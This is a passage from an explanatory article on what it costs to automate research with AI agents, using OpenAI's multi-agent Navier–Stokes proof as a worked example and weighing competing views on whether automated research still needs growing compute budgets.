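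OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). That is plausible, since the agents wrote about 300 billion tokens (pieces of text) across all the problems, which would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The Navier–Stokes work used about 130 billion of those tokens, which would cost $6.5 million. If all 10,000 agents worked for the full 88 hours, they did 880,000 hours of work at about $7 an hour. These figures leave out the cost of developing the model. OpenAI also began after hearing a rumor about related work by the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, so it had some reason to think the problem could now be solved.

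Mathematics is well suited to this kind of spending. The problem had an exact statement, so nobody had to decide what to look for. A computer can check a proof, so thousands of failed attempts do little harm as long as one succeeds. The agents also didn't need to train large models or wait for laboratory results. In AI research, testing a promising method may require an expensive training run, and the result can still be ambiguous.

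The proof also doesn't show how well research runs in parallel, since nobody knows whether 1,000 agents would have needed 100 hours or 800. But Trammell thinks coordination such as passing ideas between groups will determine how many agents are useful.

### What would still cost money

Until AI can do all of the research, companies have to pay for people as well as compute. At MiniMax, research computing costs about three times as much as staff, so replacing every employee with AI at no cost would cut combined spending on the two by only about a quarter.

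If Eth and Davidson are right and *r* stays above 1 with fixed hardware, a company that has automated its research no longer needs a growing budget. It still has to pay for electricity, repairs and any chips it rents, which could cost a developer of OpenAI's size tens of billions of dollars a year. Investors would also have to keep paying until full automation arrives. If *r* is below 1, a flat budget might be enough for about a year of fast progress, after which progress would depend more and more on buying compute.

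If Ho is right about compute, companies would have to keep paying for larger training runs and more experiments. AI systems that do research would get more progress from each dollar, but a long funding freeze would still slow progress.

If Trammell is right, companies would eventually waste money by funding more copies of the same AI researcher. They would get more from faster chips, better simulators and better ways to combine the agents' work. They could also move the surplus agents to other problems, since each problem has its own ceiling.
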